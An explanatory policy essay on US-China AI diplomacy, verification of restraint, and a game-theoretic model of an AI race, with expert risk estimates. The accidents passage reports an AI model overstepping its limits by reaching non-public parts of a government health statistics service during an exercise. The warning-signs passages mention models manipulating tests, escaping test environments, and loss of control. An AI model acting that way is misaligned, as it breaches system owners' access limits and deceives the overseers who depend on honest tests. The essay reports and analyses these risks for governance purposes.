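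The United States and China could hurt each other more than anyone could hurt either of them through the United Nations. Washington can tighten its limits on chip sales, and Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, as it did in 2025 in response to American tariffs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that rare earth supplies were still being negotiated in September 2026. These penalties work better if they are held in reserve. Washington already restricts chip sales for other reasons, so it has less left to threaten, and China might see no benefit in complying if those restrictions stayed in place anyway.

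The simplest penalty for breaking the agreement is for the other side to resume development. This needs no vote and is a credible threat, but it restarts the race the agreement was meant to prevent, so smaller penalties would have to come first.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the United States nor China has accepted inspections of its AI work by the other. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. The agreement was a statement of principle with no means of checking compliance. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks but produced no joint statement.

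The United States and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Under this arrangement, senior officials take part and meet regularly, but disputes over tariffs and chips could disrupt the talks.

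When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave a brief Chinese account of the agreement. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

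American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to open up its technology, because it was at least a year ahead. The public measures described earlier suggest a much shorter lead, but a president who believes the longer estimate has less reason to bargain.

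By November the two sides had overlapping agendas. Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three aims for the next round:

- a shared way to grade risks, including a definition of a "major" one
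- rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't
- a wider discussion that includes more countries.

The second of these would be the beginning of a real obligation. The third is the kind of global governance that Kratsios rejects.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 nuclear agreement but much less definite. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. In China's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, Xi said only that the two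 countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Monitoring would be very hard because the same drone could wait for an officer's approval or fire without it, depending on a software setting that its owner can change in seconds.

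Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, a clear change of tone from September. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report, but it is unclear whether it took place or what it produced. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

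Military talks are also moving slowly. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and disagreements inside the American government had delayed it.

### Whether the channel could lead to more

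Chris McGuire, the former White House official, suspects that the September results are near the limit of what the relationship allows. According to VOA, he thinks the dialogue could still build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Events since then mostly support his suspicion about the limit. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new curbs to strain relations. But within eight weeks Trump went from refusing to add brakes to promising joint guardrails, so the limit may move.

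Other specialists see the incident channel as a useful first step. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

Recent accidents show how the channel could be used. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing could easily take it for an attack. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's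 warning that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

A hotline reduces the danger of such misunderstandings, but it doesn't verify what each government chooses to report, and either could pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Its value as a first step depends on whether the reports that the other side can check turn out to be true. Accurate reports of small incidents would give each government some evidence of the other's honesty before the stakes are higher.

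Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a more ambitious approach in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). She thinks the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. They would settle on warning signs in advance, and would slow or pause particular kinds of development when those signs appeared. She thinks this is more realistic than a permanent limit on the pace of development. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

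This avoids having to agree on values, but most of her warning signs are hard to verify. Outsiders can partly see unusual growth in computing power, and they can test a published model for sharp gains in dangerous biological or cyber abilities. The other signs would appear first inside a company: AI doing more of the research on its own, models trying to manipulate tests, and methods that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing. Each government would need inspectors in the other's laboratories or would have to rely on the other's reports.

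Wagman's plan therefore needs some of the verification tools that Baker and colleagues describe, and the governments could start building them before they agree on any limits. They could jointly test cable monitors and sealed facilities on unimportant models, where a failure would not expose either side's secrets.

Paul Triolo, a consultant specialising in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China first each need a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no such federal system yet, so it could share with China only what companies chose to disclose or what its own agencies discovered.

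## What a risk analysis that includes the race recommends

Even if two governments could check on each other, they would still have to decide whether holding back was worth it. That depends on how they count the risks, and at present each developer mostly counts its own. Under the White House accord, for example, each company is responsible for its own technology. An accurate report on one company's model can still understate the danger because it leaves out the risks from other developers.

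### What a report on one model leaves out

A company that skips a month of tests to release a model sooner gives its competitors a reason to skip theirs. No assessment of the first company's model includes the risks those competitors then take.

The least careful developer also matters more than the typical one. Suppose five developers build AGI, four with a 1% risk of catastrophe and the fifth with a 20% risk. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is about 23%. Halving the careless developer's risk would cut the total to about 14%, while halving one careful developer's risk would cut it by less than half a percentage point. So a careful company may do more good by giving a careless rival a working safety method than by making its own model safer.

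Reports on single models also leave out war, which Rendall and colleagues count as a risk alongside losing the race and losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI could upset nuclear deterrence even if no model malfunctions. AI could add to the fear of a first strike. It could also let swarms of cheap drones do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim used force to stop them. Armed forces that relied on AI to act faster would leave leaders less time to call each other in a crisis. Tests of whether a model behaves as intended would not detect any of these dangers.

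A fuller analysis would count five outcomes:

- loss of control, either suddenly or gradually, as people hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do
- misuse by criminals, terrorists or governments
- war between great powers, including an attack meant to stop a rival's AI project
- lasting domination by a rival country, or by a few people at home who control the most powerful AI
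- benefits lost or delayed, such as medicines that arrive years later than they could have.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the main dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who doubts one danger still has reason to worry about the others. Evidence that AI systems reliably obey people could even make loss of control less likely and misuse more likely. If loss of control, misuse, war and domination each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 19%. If solving alignment removed the risk of losing control entirely, the other three would still leave about 14%. Some of that risk might remain, because people could gradually hand control to AI systems that do what they are told. Building a safe AGI wouldn't end the dangers either, since a later, more capable system could still go wrong.

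### An illustrative example

In this example, two countries are equally good at AI. Each can race, or hold back to give safety work the time it needs. The numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not forecasts.

Leading safely is worth 1 to a country. If its rival leads safely, the country gets 0.4, because it shares some of the benefits but loses power. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, whether it comes from loss of control, misuse or war.

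If both countries hold back, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and each has an even chance of leading. Each country's expected value is therefore 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.63. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 40% and each country's expected value falls to 0.42. If only one races, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the racer is 90% likely to lead.

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe | What each country expects |
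|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10% | 0.63 each |
| Only one races | 20% | 0.752 for the racer, 0.368 for the other |
| Both race | 40% | 0.42 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whether the rival holds back (0.752 against 0.63) or races (0.42 against 0.368). So both race, and each ends up with 0.42 instead of the 0.63 it would have had if both had held back.

In the table, a country that assesses only its own programme would expect racing to double the danger to 20% and raise its result to 0.752. But if the rival responded by racing too, the danger would be 40% and the result 0.42.

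### When holding back starts to pay

Racing alone becomes less attractive as it becomes more dangerous. A country that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.94 times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which falls below 0.63 once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 33%. Beyond that point, the countries are in an assurance game.

An assurance game still requires trust. If one racer were as dangerous as two, with a 40% chance of catastrophe either way, a country would have to be about 69% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If the chance were 60%, it would need to be only 27% sure.

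Including the risk of war can have the same effect as assuming the technology is more dangerous. At the original 20%, racing alone is no longer worthwhile if it also has more than about a 16% chance of provoking a war that counts as a catastrophe.

Inspections can also make holding back the better choice. Suppose the danger from racing alone stays at 20%, but inspectors may catch a cheating country in time for the other to start racing too. A country that is caught cheating expects 0.42, and one that escapes expects 0.752. If the chance of getting caught is above 37%, cheating is worth less on average than the 0.63 expected from holding back. Inspectors therefore don't have to be nearly perfect, but they might have to catch cheating within weeks.

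The 37% chance of catching a cheat that inspectors would need depends on the other numbers. It rises to 64% for a government that thinks a rival's lead would be as bad as a catastrophe. It also rises if racing adds less danger, reaching 71% if the chance of catastrophe is 15% when one country races and 20% when both do.

The game depends most on how much a country values coming second. If a rival's lead is worth more than about 0.73 to it, as Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons might suggest, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Between 0.52 and 0.73, each country would race if its rival held back but hold back if its rival raced, since a second racer would double the danger. Game theorists call this game chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken generally unrealistic for AGI, but in their model one racer creates as much danger as two. They list a danger that grows with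 the number of racers as a question for later work.

The example leaves out any losses from delay. If both countries hold back instead of racing, each gains 0.21, about a fifth of the value of leading safely. A race would be better for both only if each lost more than that from delay.

### Which beliefs favour which strategy

The same example can support any of the five strategies, depending on the inputs. Containment involves a halt in which nobody leads, so it also needs a value for that outcome. The table uses an assumed value of 0.5 for each country.

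| Strategy | Beliefs that favour it | What each country expects |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing tools | Catastrophe is a tenth as likely in every case, and a rival's lead is worth 0.9 | 0.94 if both hold back, 0.91 if both race |
| Win first | A rival's lead is as bad as a catastrophe, and one's own country would have an 80% chance of winning a race | For the favourite, 0.48 if both race and 0.45 if both hold back |
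| Deter by threat of sabotage | Nobody can check promises, but sabotage reliably stops a racer and has less than a one-in-three chance of starting a war | 0.63 while the threat works, 0.42 if both race |
| Slow down together | Haste adds a lot of danger, and inspectors have more than a 37% chance of catching a cheat in time | 0.63 if both hold back, 0.42 if both race |
| Contain by agreement | Even careful development has a 40% chance of catastrophe, and a race has 70% | 0.5 from a halt, 0.42 from careful development, 0.21 from a race |

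Under the beliefs that favour existing tools, the two countries would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but each would gain only 0.03 from an agreement. A little delay or a few intrusive inspections could easily outweigh that gain.

Racing to win is the better choice only when both beliefs in its row hold. If a rival's lead is as bad as a catastrophe but the race is even, each country expects 0.30 from racing and 0.45 from holding back. If one country is the favourite but could tolerate its rival's lead, it expects 0.53 from racing and 0.63 from holding back. When both beliefs hold, racing is only slightly better for the favourite, and the underdog expects 0.12, which would give it a strong motive to attack before it lost.

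The sabotage row assumes that an attack returns both countries to careful development unless it starts a war. The attacker then prefers sabotage to joining the race if the chance of war is below a third. But a mistaken attack is just as likely to start a war, and the row leaves out false alarms.

The result for containment depends heavily on the value of a halt, and also on whether the halt lasts. If a halt is valued at 0.5, it is better than careful development once careful development has more than about a 29% chance of catastrophe. Someone who saw a halt as a short wait for the same benefits would value it more highly and prefer it at a lower chance of catastrophe. On the numbers in the table, a halt is the best choice only if it has less than about a 28% chance of collapsing into a race.

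### What experts estimate

The example needs real estimates of the danger, and those vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 participants. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 41% and 51% of those asked put it above 10%.

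The median doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed 1,321 answers to one version of the question. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. A government that used the mean would start from an estimate about three times as high as one that used the median.

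The survey has other weaknesses. When asked about humans losing control of AI, 51% of researchers gave more than a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, but only 47% did when asked about AI advances in general. The second figure should be at least as high, because losing control is just one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different groups answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap. Opinions also change quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The survey is three years old, and Grace and colleagues warn that experts in a subject often forecast it badly.

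Professional forecasters are much less worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. With a danger that small, the example would look much like its row for existing tools.

People inside the laboratories tend to give much higher figures. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects statements from autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% but gives no date. Marcus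 Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Laboratory staff are worth listening to because they may have seen models that outsiders haven't. But those who speak publicly may be the most worried, and their estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Estimates can depend more on who answers than on what they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of about 50%, three times the researchers' mean for a similar question. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

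Asking AI for a better estimate doesn't help much. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models are probably repeating what people have published, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. An analyst who relied on them would see a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

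*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts that asked how much precautions would reduce the risks. It ran over three rounds so that the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They put the chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if nothing changed, and at 7% with practical, cost-effective precautions. With such precautions, their estimate for misaligned AI fell by about eight points to 9%.

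These figures look alarming partly because a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and one severe hurricane can cost that much. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. They also asked about competition as a separate risk, although it works mainly by making other risks worse. The figures for different risks therefore overlap, and adding them together would count some of the same risk twice.

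The change between the two scenarios is more useful than either figure, because a government deciding whether to hold back needs to know how much danger haste adds. Williams said his estimate assumed no slowdown, but most people don't say whether theirs assume a race. Saeri and colleagues' experts thought precautions would roughly halve the danger, while the example assumes holding back cuts it to a quarter. If halving is closer to the truth, holding back together is still better than a race, but an agreement needs much better inspections, as in the case with the 71% threshold.

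### Measures that hold up across beliefs

Because the estimates differ so widely, governments should look for measures that are worth taking under most of them. Five measures do well by this standard, although two of them could also make racing more tempting.

Incident reporting is the cheapest of these measures. It helps a country that relies on existing tools see what is going wrong, and it helps a country trying to win the race decide when to use its lead to work on safety. States that deter each other by threatening sabotage are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack if they have a record of accidents. Reports can embarrass companies and show attackers how an incident happened, so a regulator could receive the details in confidence and publish only a summary.

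Research on verification also costs little compared with what it could make possible. In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so a country that is holding back benefits from being able to show it. Even a government that intends to win the race would need inspections to enforce the deal that Aschenbrenner wants to offer China afterwards. If AI turns out to be fairly safe, the government has wasted only a research budget. Starting inspections is a bigger step that people who think the danger is small could reasonably refuse.

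Better security against theft helps any country that wants to keep a lead, keeps dangerous models away from criminals, and stops a careful company's work from ending up with the least careful developer. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, experts generally place AI companies at the second or third of five security levels, and the companies are very unlikely to reach the fourth or fifth within a few months.

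Better security would remove one of the reasons not to race, a drawback that appears only when the analysis includes the race. A lead is worth less if rivals can easily steal it. In the example, racing alone is no longer worthwhile if the racer's chance of leading falls below about 65%, and easy theft could lower it that far. Better security is probably still worth having, because a stolen model can do harm in anybody's hands, but it works best together with measures that make racing less attractive.

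Shared safety research has the widest support. In the 2023 survey, 70% of the researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Rendall and colleagues think shared research might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, because no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Even without an agreement, a country that solved part of the alignment problem could publish the solution, and others would have good reason to adopt it. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety.

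Safer AI also makes racing more tempting. Suppose shared research halved the chance of catastrophe in every case in the example. If both countries raced, each country's expected payoff would be 0.56 instead of 0.42. But racing alone would be safer too, so inspectors would need a 63% chance of catching a cheat, up from 37%. If this broke an agreement that would otherwise have held, each country's expected payoff would fall from 0.63 to 0.56. This is a good reason to work on verification alongside safety research.

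Agreed triggers commit developers or countries to slow down only if certain warning signs appear, such as a model escaping its test environment. People who disagree about the danger can accept triggers more easily than a fixed limit. If a trigger would lead to a 90-day pause, someone who thinks it has a 5% chance of being met expects to lose four and a half days on average, while someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects an average pause of 54 days and welcomes it. It is difficult to choose signs that appear early enough and that a rival can't hide.

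### Where the advice splits

Other decisions, such as whether to slow down now or wait for a trigger, depend on beliefs that more evidence may not settle soon. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, if any change affected every project equally. About 35% wanted slower progress, 39% wanted faster, and 27% preferred the current speed. They disagreed even though the question had removed the fear of falling behind. Their answers might be different now that progress has sped up.

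Proposals also differ on how well to secure AGI projects against other governments, because deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can still reach the projects. The choice between slowing down and halting depends mainly on whether careful development is safe enough. How hard to push for a lead depends on how bad it would be to come second, which is partly a value judgement.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) similarly compares three strategies, but its variables are how hard alignment is and how soon AI will be able to do any job that a person can do remotely.

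- Cooperative development uses national and international rules to keep trustworthy developers ahead, and spreads defensive AI widely. They favour it when alignment is easy and there is plenty of time, and with 20 years or more they favour it however hard alignment is.
- Strategic advantage means that the United States or a group of allies takes over the leading laboratories and races ahead. They favour it when alignment is easy or moderately hard and the technology is less than about five years away.
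- A global moratorium stops the most advanced development. They favour it when alignment is very hard, unless there is a lot of time, and also when the technology is only two or three years away, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

Time matters in their analysis because laws, treaties and defences take years to build. It also matters in the example, because inspectors have to catch cheating before it succeeds. If AGI is less than five years away, as several company leaders expect, Martin and colleagues would rarely recommend ordinary cooperation. They would mostly recommend racing or halting, the two strategies that differ most, depending on how hard alignment is.

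Their map is limited because it assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no other reason to prefer one, though they judge cooperative development the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest. It also shows the best choice for each level of alignment difficulty, but nobody yet knows how hard alignment is. If careful development has a 5% chance of catastrophe when alignment is easy and 80% when it is hard, then in the worked example a halt worth 0.5 is the better choice for anyone who thinks there is more than about a 31% chance that alignment is hard, so a person could think alignment is probably easy and still prefer to stop.

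When governments are this uncertain, it matters whether they can change strategy later. Martin and colleagues think a country that starts with cooperative development can later switch to racing or to a moratorium. A country that starts by racing would struggle to switch to either of the other strategies, because racing would have damaged the trust they need. Moving from a moratorium to cooperative development might be possible, but if chips kept improving during the halt, lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities.
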